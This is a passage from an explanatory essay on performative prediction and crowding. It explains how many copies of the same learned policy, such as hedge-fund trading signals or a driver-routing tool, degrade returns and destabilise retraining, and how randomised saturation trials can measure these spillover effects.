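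The week after the August 2007 losses, Goldman Sachs's finance chief, David Viniar, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row." If returns followed a normal distribution, even one such day would be practically impossible. More likely, the standard deviation was estimated from a period without large forced sales and was far too low. Copying may also have made the strategy look safer before the losses. Funds that buy falling shares and short rising ones dampen price movements, and Khandani and Lo point out that the resulting low volatility can seem to justify more borrowing.

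The earlier example shows how much the number of copies can matter. Suppose bad news lowers the price by 2%, and every fund again starts with $25 million of capital and $100 million of shares. A historical test that ignores a fund's own effect on prices would show a loss of 8% of the fund's capital.

| Funds with the same shares | Total fall in price | Loss of each fund's capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 11% |
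| 2 | 4.5% | 17% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 31% |
| 4 | 16.3% | 52% |

The news and the trading rule are the same in every row. Even an accurate record of a single fund's losses would not show the 52% loss, because a single fund never triggers sales by others.

Outside finance, copies of a learned policy face the same danger only if one copy's action makes things worse for the others and they respond by taking the same action. A trial with few copies can then measure the average result correctly and still miss the worst losses. Users can reduce the risk by keeping spare capacity, as a fund does when it borrows less than its lenders allow. But a fund that borrows less gives up profit, while other funds share the benefit of steadier prices. Khandani and Lo therefore doubt that funds would keep an agreement to borrow less unless someone enforced it.

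## Performative prediction and the effect of adding copies

When a policy starts to earn less, its developer will usually retrain it on recent data. If many copies are in use, those data partly record what the copies did, so each new version learns from circumstances that the previous version helped create. The theory of performative prediction gives conditions under which this repeated retraining settles on a stable policy, and shows why that policy may still be a poor one.

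### A model that changes its own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that uses a model to predict which borrowers will default. The bank charges risky-looking borrowers more interest, and the higher payments make them more likely to default. The model's predictions therefore affect the outcomes the bank later uses to judge the model.

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues replace that source with a distribution map, D. It takes a model's parameters, θ, and returns D(θ), the distribution of the data that appear once the model is in use. They then define a model's performative risk:

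PR(θ) = expected loss of θ on data drawn from D(θ)

Changing θ now has two effects, because it changes both the predictions and the data.

A small trading example makes the definitions concrete. A trader's whole policy is one number, the position t to take in a signal. Buying pushes up the price, so the return per unit is 1 − 0.5t. Holding the position costs t²/2, which stands for risk and financing. The profit is

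t × (1 − 0.5t) − t²/2 = t − t²

and the performative risk is the same quantity with its sign reversed. Profit peaks at 0.25, when t is 1/2. That position is performatively optimal, meaning that it does best once we count its own effect on the data.

A trader who ignores this effect will miss the optimum. Such a trader takes the observed return r as given and chooses the position t that maximises t × r − t²/2, which gives t = r. Data from before anyone traded on the signal show a return of 1, so the first position is 1. The return then falls to 0.5, the retrained policy holds 0.5, and the return recovers to 0.75. With further retraining, the positions converge to 2/3, where the return is also 2/3 and retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. Here it earns 0.222, or 11% less than the optimum.

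The trader could not detect this loss from recent data. If the return is 2/3, then 2/3 is the best position. The trader would have to try a smaller position to discover that the return goes up. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, compares stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

### Retraining with more copies

Now let n traders use the same policy and retrain it at the same time. The return becomes 1 − 0.5nt, and retraining gives

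next t = 1 − 0.5nt

| Round | One copy | Two copies | Three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0 | −1.625 |
| 5 | 0.688 | 1 | 3.438 |

With two copies, the traders alternate between holding no position and holding a position of 1. When both stay out, the signal appears to return 1. When both hold a position of 1, the return is zero and each loses 0.5 in holding costs. With three copies, every correction is larger than the error it corrects, so the positions swing further and further between buying and selling short. Retraining does not find the stable positions, which are 0.5 for two copies and 0.4 for three.

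Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. This movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be shifted to turn the old distribution into the new one. In the trading example, raising t by 0.1 lowers the return by 0.05n, so ε is 0.5n.

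The strong convexity, γ, measures how sharply the loss curves upward around the best choice. The more sharply it curves, the less a change in the data moves that choice. The holding cost of t²/2 makes γ equal to 1.

The smoothness, β, measures how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change, so despite the name, a larger β means a less smooth loss. Here the slope is t − r, so β is also 1.

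Having n copies multiplies the sensitivity by n and doesn't change the other two quantities, so the condition becomes 0.5n < 1. One copy satisfies it, two are exactly at the boundary, and three violate it.

In the proof, a change in the data moves the retrained model by at most β/γ times as much, and that change in the model then moves the data by at most ε times as much. If the product εβ/γ is below 1, every round of retraining brings the model closer to the stable point. In the example, the product is 0.5n for n copies, so the distance to the stable position halves each round with one copy, stays the same with two and grows by half with three.

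Retraining converges with more copies when the holding cost is higher. If holding t costs t² instead of t²/2, γ doubles, the retrained position is half as large, and retraining converges with up to three copies. (This uses the version of the theorem in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey, where β covers only changes in the data.) Without a holding cost, retraining may never converge. Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample with a loss that has no curvature, which is easy to adapt to trading. Suppose the return is −0.01t and a trader always takes the largest allowed position, either 1 long or 1 short, on whichever side would have made money last time. Each position makes the opposite one look better, so the trader switches sides forever, however small the price impact is.

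Abrupt responses also break the guarantee. In another of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so no forecast can be stable. The forced sales of August 2007 were somewhat similar, because a slightly larger position can push a fund over its lender's limit and force it to sell. Since ε is a worst case over every pair of models, one such abrupt response can rule out the guarantee even if the market responds smoothly almost all the time.

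### Several learners and what they earn

The traders discussed so far shared one policy. In *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022) let each learner train its own model on data that depend on all the learners' models. In one of their examples, several mapping apps forecast travel times, drivers choose routes based on all the forecasts, and every app then observes the same traffic.

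They prove that simultaneous retraining converges if

ρ = √(sum over learners of (εᵢβᵢ/γ)²) < 1

where εᵢ is the sensitivity of learner i's data to all the models together. For n copies in the trading example, εᵢ is 0.5√n, and ρ works out at 0.5n. The threshold is the same as before.

The result also covers learners who are not copies, but for them its condition can be stricter than necessary. With n traders in n unrelated markets, each affecting only one price, ρ is 0.5√n, which reaches 1 with four traders. Yet each trader would still settle at 2/3, as it would alone, so a group of learners can violate the condition and still be stable. The risk of instability comes from learners who move the same data in the same direction, which agrees with DeMiguel and colleagues' point that traders with unrelated signals impose lower costs on one another.

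Narang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of equilibrium. In a performatively stable equilibrium, each learner does as well as possible given the current data. In a Nash equilibrium, each learner also accounts for its own effect on the data. The table also shows the profit the traders could make by agreeing on one position. For two or more copies, the figures for the stable equilibrium assume a gentler form of retraining that does reach it.

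| Copies | Profit each, stable | Profit each, Nash | Profit each, by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.222 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.160 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.080 | 0.111 | 0.125 |
| 9 | 0.017 | 0.028 | 0.050 |

Some of the decline is unavoidable, because even traders who cooperate have to share one signal. Competing with each other reduces their profit further, and ignoring their own effect on prices reduces it further still. A single stable copy makes 89% of the best possible profit, while nine stable copies make about a third of it. Narang and colleagues describe the general comparison between these equilibria and the best joint outcome as an open question, so the ordering in the table may not hold in general.

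At the stable point, each copy's forecast is accurate. With nine copies, each expects a return of 0.18 and gets it, but profit per copy is 93% below what a single copy earns at its stable point. A developer who monitored only forecast errors would conclude that retraining had fixed the problem, even though it had not restored the profit lost to the other copies.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data respond weakly to the model. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. This bound is too loose to be useful in the example. If positions must lie between 0 and 1, L is 1 and the bound for a single copy is also 1, which is the whole range, while the actual distance is 1/6.

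### Learning more slowly

The retraining so far jumps straight to the position that looks best. A more cautious developer could move only a fraction η of the way each round. The distance to the stable position is then multiplied by

1 − η × (1 + 0.5n)

and retraining converges as long as this number stays between −1 and 1. With η at 0.5, it converges for up to five copies. With η at 0.1, it converges for up to 37. But for any fixed η, some number of copies is too many. A developer who tests one copy will see it settle even at full speed, so the test gives no warning that a wide release needs smaller steps.

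Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, prove a similar result for learners with a more realistic training method. Their motivating example is hedge funds that all forecast the same price. Each fund fits a linear model to the same features, and the outcome moves against the sum of the models, each weighted by its fund's influence λᵢ, which could represent the fund's capital. The funds then adjust their models gradually from round to round.

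For a given set of funds, the models converge if the learning rates are small enough, but at any fixed learning rate the system becomes chaotic once the total influence, L = λ₁ + … + λₙ, passes a threshold. Chaotic here means that paths from certain different starting points repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate again, so a tiny error in the starting point eventually ruins any long-range forecast. Because the weights in these models have to stay between 0 and 1, they fluctuate irregularly instead of growing without limit like the positions in the simple trading example.

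In their simulation, the weight on one feature has a stable value of 0.7, but the weight behaves chaotically when the learning rate is 0.05 and the total influence, L, is 14. Their equation implies that, at this learning rate, weights near 0.7 stop converging to it once L reaches about 8.5. Reducing the learning rate to 0.005 raises that limit to about 94.

The chaos proof applies to strict copies, meaning funds that start from the same model and learn at the same rate. It covers only models with two features, and Piliouras and Yu leave open whether other learning methods produce the same behavior. They also score the funds on accuracy, so the stable outcome that is optimal in their model could still disappoint a fund that cares about profit.

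Markets may respond slowly too. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the current model. In one version, a fraction δ of the population reacts to the latest model each round and the rest behaves as before. In the trading example, with retraining every round, δ has the same effect as η. A market that adjusts halfway each round can accommodate five copies instead of one.

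Slow adjustment also hides the damage. Suppose nine traders each take a position of 1 at once, and the market moves a tenth of the remaining distance to its new level each round. The return falls from 1 to 0.55, then 0.15, then −0.22, and approaches −3.5. An observer would see gradual decay, although all the copying happened at the start. Anyone who evaluated the policy after two rounds would report a positive return.

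Memory can make retraining less likely to converge when the feedback reinforces itself. In one of Brown, Hod and Kalemaj's examples, each outcome equals 1 plus ε times the previous outcome plus ε times the current forecast. The original theory, which has no memory, would suggest that retraining converges for any ε below 1. With memory, it converges only for ε below 1/2, and at 0.6 the forecasts grow without limit.

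They also study a developer who waits for the data to settle before retraining. Under the conditions of their theorems, both this method and retraining every round converge. The trading example can fall outside those conditions. With three copies and a market that adjusts halfway each round, retraining every round converges, but waiting for the market to adjust fully brings back the growing swings in the earlier table.

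### Self-negating and self-fulfilling predictions

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace concern about this kind of feedback to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change what people did and so become wrong. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true. If the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes. In the trading example with three copies, that forecast is a return of 0.4. Their argument shows that such a forecast exists, but not that retraining will find it.

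A prediction is self-negating if acting on it makes it less true. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of drivers leaving a concert while an accident partly blocks the main road. A navigation system sends them down a small country road, which then becomes so congested that it is no longer the fastest route. When alpha decays through copying, the trading signal is a self-negating prediction, because traders who act on it use up the returns it predicts.

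A self-fulfilling prediction becomes more likely to come true when people act on it. If a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and so displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives the example of an inflation forecast that leads people to buy goods early, which drives up prices.

The sign of the feedback doesn't affect the convergence condition, since ε measures only the size of the response, but it greatly affects the copies' returns. Suppose buying raises the later return, so that the return is 1 + 0.25nt.

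| Copies | Stable position | Profit each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | None | Grows every round |

Here each new copy makes the others look better, and once there are four copies, the positions grow without bound. Crowded momentum trading can look like this for a while, but Lou and Polk found that the gains later reversed.

Self-fulfilling feedback can also make an exaggerated forecast score best. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin. In a version with round numbers, an event has a 60% chance if the published forecast is 50%, and every extra ten percentage points of forecast add two points to the true chance. The stable forecast is 62.5%, which exactly matches the true chance it produces. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 66.7%, although the event then happens only 63.3% of the time. This forecast is less accurate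 but scores better because it makes the event more predictable. Chan proves more generally that scoring rules that reward honesty when forecasts have no influence on the outcome stop doing so when forecasts do, except in special cases such as a true chance of 50%.

### Option prices and market makers

The best-known case of a self-fulfilling theory in finance is the Black–Scholes formula. An option to buy a share gives its owner the right to purchase it at a fixed price by a certain date. In 1973, Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for pricing such options, and the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened the same year. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the exchange's history and found that early prices often differed from the formula's but moved closer as traders adopted it. Traders carried printed sheets of formula prices, sold options priced above them and bought those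 priced below, which pushed market prices towards the formula's.

MacKenzie called this "Barnesian" performativity, meaning that people's use of an economic theory makes the economy more like the theory. The better fit alone does not prove that this happened, because trading costs also fell and borrowing became easier in the same years, which brought the market closer to the formula's assumptions regardless of who was using it. The fit also worsened after the crash of October 1987, and since then options that protect against large falls in the market have typically cost more than the formula implies.

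The formula is also an example of a prediction that is self-fulfilling and self-negating at once. Traders who used it made its prices more accurate, which closed the gaps between market prices and formula prices that they had been profiting from. The warehouse signal described at the start works the same way. When more traders copy it, the shares it identifies as too cheap rise in price sooner, which confirms the judgment and removes the high returns.

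Kleitsikas, Leonardos and Ventre (2025), in *Performative Market Making*, turn the idea into equations for market makers. They assume that the price s drifts towards r, the valuation that the dominant strategy implies:

change in s = ε × (r − s) × elapsed time + random noise

In their first model, the dominant market makers believe the price will rise steadily. Suppose it is now 100 and they expect it to be 100.5 at the end of the period. They quote prices around 100.5, which pulls the price up. If ε is 1 and the period has length 1, the price ends at 100.25 on average, so their belief causes half of the rise they expected. If ε were 2, it would cause the full rise. A market maker who knows about this feedback can predict its effect and, when ε is small, sell to the dominant market makers at prices that are too high.

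Copies therefore face a further cost that the models of shared capacity leave out, because a rival who understands their common policy can predict the price movements they will cause. Kleitsikas and colleagues show that the only stable strategy in this model makes no prediction about the direction of the price.

The second model concerns market makers who have bought more shares than they want. The standard strategy is to lower their quotes to attract buyers. When everyone with too many shares does this, the price falls predictably, and market makers who allow for the fall have to lower their quotes further. With ε at 1 and a full period of length 1 left, the stable strategy's discount is 1.72 times the standard one. The calculation assumes, for simplicity, that market makers expect their holdings to stay the same.

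Kleitsikas and colleagues assume the drift and then simulate markets that contain it, so their results show what would follow from the drift but are not evidence that real prices behave this way. They also use "performatively optimal" for the best response to a fixed dominant strategy. As Perdomo and colleagues use the term, an optimal strategy would have to do best after it had itself been widely adopted.

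### Who can move the data

A forecaster can profit from moving the data only if it has enough influence to move them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure of this influence called performative power, which is the largest average change in people's data that a firm could cause by choosing among its possible actions. A navigation service with millions of users can redirect traffic, but it can redirect less if a competitor takes half of those users.

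"Performative Power" reports several theoretical results about a firm's power to change its users' behavior through its algorithm. A monopolist has the most power. The ability to tailor predictions to individuals increases this power, and alternatives for users reduce it. Two firms with perfectly interchangeable services have none, just as two sellers of identical goods can compete each other's profits down to zero. A firm without this power gains nothing from trying to steer its users, so it can only fit its model to current conditions.

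The feedback remains when a market is split among many users who follow the same policy and retrain it together. Suppose that nine traders equally divide the capital that one trader used to manage. Each can now change the return by only a ninth as much, so allowing for its own effect makes little difference to each trader. But if all nine follow the same policy and retrain it together, the return responds to them exactly as it did to the single trader. The sensitivity depends on the total capital behind the policy, regardless of how many owners share it, so it rises when copies bring in new capital.

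A developer that updates the model for all nine traders can move the return as much as a single large trader could, even though none of its customers can. Competition between developers would reduce this power if their models behaved differently. If the models learned the same policy from the same data, each developer would have less power, but the combined effect on the market would remain.

### Traders who learn, enter and leave

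The theory fits markets least well in how it describes the data's response to a model. Perdomo and colleagues state that the distribution map stays fixed, so using the same model at two different times must produce the same data. In the trading example, this means the signal's original strength, the price impact and the number of copies never change.

In a real market, traders join until profits no longer cover their fixed costs. If running the policy costs 0.05 a round, a fourth copy can still join, because each copy then earns 0.056 at the stable position, but a fifth would reduce that profit to 0.041. Full-speed retraining already fails with two copies, so entry can carry a market past the point where its traders' learning is stable. Once the swings begin, traders lose money and some leave. Retraining may then settle, and the signal may look attractive again. A fixed map cannot describe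 this cycle, because the number of rivals the policy faces changes from year to year.

*Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) covers part of this problem. Its population is divided into groups, and each group's share of the data changes with the model's accuracy on that group. People can join or leave, but the data distribution within each group stays fixed, so the framework would not cover traders who join a market and then change their methods.

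Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, relax the fixed map in another way. They treat each round's data as a mixture. A fraction 1 − w responds to the model, and a fraction w comes from a source that changes over time for outside reasons. The convergence condition loosens to

ε < γ / ((1 − w) × β)

If half of the data in the trading example came from the outside source, and that source stayed constant, retraining would settle with up to three copies. When the source changes, the stable policy changes too, and the retrained policy lags behind it. Lee and Zrnic's limit on the resulting loss grows with the total distance the stable policy moves. Retraining on recent data therefore works well when outside conditions drift slowly, but may work badly when they change suddenly.

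Their mixture can represent copying together with a general change such as cheaper trading. The first part covers responses to the current model alone, and the second covers changes independent of it. Rivals who react to a policy's success do not fit naturally into either part. As they learn to recognise the policy, the same position may move prices more than before, raising ε.

The thresholds in this section therefore depend on the numbers chosen for the example, and "two copies" is not a forecast for a real market. The experiments do not provide better numbers, because Perdomo and colleagues used real credit records but assumed how loan applicants would respond to the bank's model, and Narang and colleagues built a partly simulated example from ride-share data. Applying the condition to an actual trading policy would require knowing how strongly the data respond when more capital follows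 the policy.

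## Why past data cannot show how a copied policy will perform

Schmitt proves that past prices cannot show how strongly a market responds to a policy if nobody acted on the policy's forecasts during the period the prices cover, no matter how long that period was.

### The same records from different markets

The proof compares two kinds of error. Historical risk is a model's expected error when nobody acts on its forecasts, and deployment risk is its expected error when a given share of people do. Deployment risk is close to performative risk, but it also depends on how many people use the model. A backtest, which runs a trading rule on past data, estimates historical risk, but an investor who is about to use the rule needs to know its deployment risk.

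Take the earlier signal that is worth 60 basis points a month when nobody trades on it, and write its return as

return = 60 + β × A + noise

where A is the amount invested, in millions of dollars, and β is the change in the return for each $1 million. Suppose trading has no effect in one market, so β is 0, while in another each $1 million lowers the return by 0.1 basis points, so β is −0.1.

| Amount invested | Average return if β = 0 | Average return if β = −0.1 |
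|---|---|---|
| $0 | 60 | 60 |
| $300 million | 60 | 30 |
| $600 million | 60 | 0 |

If nobody invested in the past, A was always 0, and so was β × A. Any series of past returns is then equally likely in both markets, so a method that uses only those returns must give the same estimate of deployment risk for both. But the true risks differ. If the model forecasts 60 basis points and investors put in $300 million, the expected squared error in the first market is the variance of the noise. In the second it is 900 higher, because the forecast is 30 basis points too high. The estimate is therefore wrong for at least one market. More history doesn't help, because A is 0 in the extra months too.

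Real price histories usually include some trading on the signal, but we can estimate the effect of that trading only if its amount varied. Suppose funds always had $300 million in the signal and earned 30 basis points on average. With no money in it, the signal could earn 60 if β is −0.1, or 30 if β is 0. At $600 million, it would earn nothing in the first case and still earn 30 in the second. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on performative prediction, describes a similar problem for models that learn from data their earlier forecasts influenced. Once people act on the forecasts, later observations partly hide the process the model is supposed to predict.

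A backtest can be good enough if the policy has little effect on the outcome. Schmitt shows that the gap between the two risks is at most the size of the action, times the most that each unit of action can shift the outcome, times the most that each unit of shift can change the error. If each $1 million invested moves the return by at most 0.1 basis points, a fund that invests $10 million moves it by at most 1 basis point. A complicated model used to invest a little money may therefore have a more reliable backtest than a simple rule used to invest billions. But the 0.1 limit has to come from evidence other than the backtest, and the 1 basis point limit for one fund won't hold for 60 copies of it.

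### When the best forecaster on past data loses

Feedback can also change which of two models is better. In Schmitt's second result, a signal H has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If nobody acts, the outcome is H plus noise, and in the worked example the noise has a variance of 0.25. One forecaster predicts H, and a cautious one predicts a quarter of H. If c is the fraction of H that a forecaster predicts, α the adoption share and γ the strength of the feedback, then

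outcome = H − γ × α × c × H + noise

Subtracting the outcome from the forecast, squaring and averaging gives

expected squared error = (c × (1 + γα) − 1)² + 0.25

For the full forecaster, c is 1 and the first term is (γα)². For the cautious forecaster, c is 0.25 and the first term is (0.25 × (1 + γα) − 1)². The two errors are equal when γα = 1 − 0.25 × (1 + γα), which gives γα = 0.6. Schmitt sets γ at 1.35, so the ranking reverses at an adoption share of 0.6 / 1.35, or about 0.44.

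| Adoption share | Error of the full forecaster | Error of the cautious forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.70 | 1.14 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 2.07 | 0.42 |

At full adoption, the full forecaster predicts H and the outcome is −0.35H plus noise, so prices tend to move opposite to the forecast. The cautious forecaster gets more accurate as adoption rises, but only because trading pulls the outcome down towards a forecast that was initially too low. At full adoption, a forecaster that predicted 43% of H would do better than either, and its only error would be the noise. Finding that 43% requires knowing γ, which the past data do not show.

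A smaller forecast error doesn't always mean a larger profit. If traders take positions in proportion to the forecast, the full forecaster remains more profitable until γα reaches 0.8, which corresponds to an adoption share of 0.59. At adoption shares between 0.44 and 0.59, the cautious forecaster is more accurate but earns less.

The table also assumes that everyone who acts uses the same forecaster. If one small fund switches to the cautious forecast while everybody else keeps the full one, the outcome is still −0.35H. The fund's error is 0.61 instead of 0.42, and it loses money, though less than the others. It can't get the better result unless the others switch too.

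Schmitt tests neither the theorems nor the illustration on market data. The value of 1.35 is assumed for the example. Schmitt cites McLean and Pontiff's findings and the losses of August 2007 as real cases of the same mechanism, but neither gives a value for γ. The theorem proves that a ranking can reverse, but it does not show how often real trading models reach that point.

### Varying the action at random

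Schmitt proposes varying the action and measuring the response. Suppose a fund flips a coin each month to decide whether to invest nothing or $300 million in the signal. If the return averages 60 basis points in months when the fund invests nothing and 30 in months when it invests $300 million, then β is −0.1 basis points per million dollars. The coin flip matters because a fund that chose its own months would probably invest more when it expected high returns, which could make its trading seem to raise them.

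Monthly returns are too noisy for this to work well. If they have a standard deviation of 300 basis points, as in the warehouse example, measuring the 30-point difference with a standard error of 15 would take 1,600 months, or 133 years. A trader can learn much faster by varying the size or timing of individual orders and watching the price over the next few minutes. Prices vary much less over minutes than over months, and there are many more orders than months.

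Schmitt's third result bounds the error of such an estimate, and the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations. The result assumes that the action is random given everything known beforehand and varies enough for its effect to be measured. It also assumes that the effect is linear, so that twice the trading moves the price twice as far, and that the effect appears within a short time.

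The linear assumption matters most when a small test is used to predict the effect of a wide release. Schmitt notes that price impact in real markets tends to grow with the square root of the order size. Suppose a test finds that $3 million lowers the return by 3 basis points. A linear rule implies that $300 million would lower it by 300, while a square-root rule implies 30. A linear rule can also underestimate the effect, since forced selling can make the response much stronger once enough funds hold the same shares.

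Short-term measurements leave out rivals who later learn to recognise the policy and new traders who join because it is profitable. A fund can measure how its orders move prices over an afternoon and still not know what its strategy will earn after others have copied it for two years.

Schmitt also suggests simulating the market and plotting a model's performance at different levels of adoption. This would be a more useful test than a single backtest score, but the simulator's builders have to choose how prices respond to trading, and the whole curve will be wrong if they choose badly.

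### Using data from a model already in use

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows when a developer can measure a model's effect without a new experiment. The developer must have recorded the model's predictions along with the inputs and outcomes, and few public datasets include all three.

Even a complete record may not be enough, because most models always give the same prediction for the same input. Suppose a lender's model uses one number, x, and the outcome is 2x + 3 × prediction. If the model predicts x, the outcome in the data is always 5x. The data would look the same if the outcome depended only on the input or only on the prediction, so past data cannot show what would happen under a new model that made different predictions.

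The paper gives three ways to separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of the input it is based on. In the first, the lender adds a little random noise to its predictions, so similar borrowers receive different predictions and the differences in their outcomes show the predictions' effect. The second works when the model is more complicated than the input's own effect. If the model predicts x² and the input's own effect is a straight line, any curve in the outcomes must come from the predictions. The third applies to models that sort people into categories, such as high and low risk. Borrowers just above and just below the cutoff are nearly identical, so a jump in outcomes at the cutoff measures the effect of the category. The second and third methods both assume that the effects of the input and the prediction add together.

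Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these conditions on US census records with simulated effects of the predictions added. A small amount of noise was enough to recover the effect. But when the predictions were a fixed linear function of the inputs, using them as an extra input made forecasts worse once a different model was in use.

All three methods assume that one person's prediction does not affect another person's outcome, and copying breaks this assumption. A fund that randomly varies its own $1 million order learns how that order affects the price, but not what happens when 600 funds place the same order. The paper warns that changing one person's prediction can have a different effect from releasing a new model to everyone.

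Researchers can also avoid an experiment if they know the rule by which the environment responds. New York City assigns students to high schools with a published algorithm that uses their ranked choices. In *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) could therefore rerun the assignment with rankings altered as if students had followed a recommender. They started with students whose estimated chance of an offer from a program was at least 99%. When the simulated recommender suggested every suitable program to all of them, acceptance rates dropped steeply as more students followed the advice. Students with the fewest good programs nearby suffered most.

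The past data were informative here because the researchers only had to assume how many students would follow the advice, and the published algorithm determined the rest. Stock prices have no such published rule. The researchers then limited how many students received each recommendation and tried the system on real applicants. Of the 444 students who received recommendations, 5.6% got into a recommended program, compared with 3.3% of the 822 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.071). No recommended program rejected any of the 444. That is encouraging, but a trial of this size could not have caused much crowding, so the evidence about wide use still comes from the simulation.

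### Trials that vary the share of people treated

When the response to wider adoption is unknown, researchers can randomise the share of people who adopt a policy. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) did this in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* with a French program that paid private agencies to help unemployed graduates find work. They were concerned that people who received help might take jobs that other job seekers would otherwise have found.

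The researchers sorted 235 local labor markets into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned each area a different share of eligible job seekers to be offered help: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They chose the job seekers in each area at random. Eligible people were under 30, had at least a two-year degree and had been out of steady work for about six months or more. The main results cover 11,806 people who were not working at the start and answered a survey eight months later.

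In areas without the program, 37.6% had a stable job by then. In areas with it, people who received an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than those who did not. Researchers running an ordinary trial would have reported this figure as the program's benefit. But people without an offer in these areas were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than people in areas without the program. Compared with areas without the program, an offer raised the chance of a stable job by only 0.3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

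*Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects Using Exposure Contrasts* (2024) gives the standard names for these quantities. The direct effect compares treated and untreated people when the same share of people is treated (2.5 points). The indirect effect compares people with the same treatment at different shares (−2.1), and the total effect is the sum of the two. Copying affects outcomes through the indirect effect, which an ordinary trial cannot measure because everyone in it faces the same share.

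The French estimate of the indirect effect is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.3 points. The effect was much larger, at −7.7 points, among people in high-unemployment areas who entered the program late, as the 2008 recession took hold. Elsewhere it was close to zero. This makes sense if people were competing for a limited number of jobs, and it means the same adoption share can cause very different amounts of harm in different conditions.

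Only about a third of those offered help enrolled. J-PAL, a research network that includes the trial's authors, notes that people who declined still faced the extra competition. Crépon and colleagues estimate that for every 1,000 participants, 36 found a stable job because of the program, while 48 of the roughly 2,300 untreated people in the same areas lost out on one. The margin of error for the net result easily includes zero. Ignoring the indirect effect would have produced an estimate of 57 jobs gained.

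The trial provides less evidence about how the harm grows with adoption. The table shows the change in the chance of having a stable job, in percentage points, compared with areas without the program.

| Share offered help | People with an offer | People without an offer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| 50% | −3.1 | −2.6 |
| 75% | 0.0 | −3.9 |
| 100% | +2.0 | |

The losses in the last column grow steadily, as expected from competition, but their standard errors are between 1.5 and 2.5 points, so the true losses could be the same whatever share of graduates was offered help. Any differences are hard to detect partly because eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers on average. Raising the share of graduates offered help from 25% to 75% therefore raised the share of all young job seekers offered help by less than ten points.

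*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023) reports a later trial of advice from software, involving about 92,000 people receiving unemployment benefits in Denmark. Some saw how many vacancies matched their profile, some saw occupations that similar workers had successfully moved into, and some saw both. The researchers randomly varied the share of people receiving advice across regions. Where less than 50% received it, advice raised working hours and earnings by 8.5% to 9.5% over the next year. Where more than 75% received it, people with advice did no better than the control group.

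This is closer to copying a trading signal than the French case is, because the people who lost out were other users of the advice, not job seekers without it. Records of job applications suggest that this happened because, in regions where a high share of job seekers received advice, they applied for occupations where they faced more competition from others with advice. A small trial could have measured the 9% gain correctly and still been misleading about the effect of a national release.

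### Testing an AI policy at 10%, 50% and 90%

A developer could use the same design before releasing an AI system widely. Suppose a company has built a tool that shows ride-hailing drivers where to wait for passengers. The company randomly divides 80 cities into four groups, in which 0%, 10%, 50% and 90% of drivers get the tool, and chooses the drivers in each city at random. The hourly earnings below are invented.

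| Share with the tool | Drivers with it | Drivers without it | All drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| 10% | $23.00 | $19.80 | $20.12 |
| 50% | $21.00 | $19.40 | $20.20 |
| 90% | $20.00 | $19.00 | $19.90 |

Within every city, drivers with the tool earn more than drivers without it. A company that compared drivers only within cities would find a benefit no matter how many had the tool, and each driver would be right to want it. But when 90% of drivers have the tool, those drivers earn the same as they would if nobody had it, and the average driver earns slightly less.

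The trial must calculate adoption shares among everyone who competes for the same passengers. If the company's customers are a fifth of a city's drivers, giving the tool to 90% of them produces an adoption share of only 18%. The trial should also retrain the tool as often as the company would after release, using data from all the tool's users, because retraining that settles when few drivers use the tool can become unstable when many do. It should last long enough for drivers without the tool to adapt.

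The method needs cities that do not affect one another. In *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*, Liu, Shaikh and Zhong (2026) state the usual assumption that a person's outcome depends only on whether that person is treated and on how many people in the same cluster are. If drivers respond to crowding by moving to the next city, the comparison is no longer valid. Trading strategies are harder to test because funds worldwide trade in the same market. Researchers could randomise which shares a strategy covers, but funds would probably move money between shares, spreading the effects to those left out.

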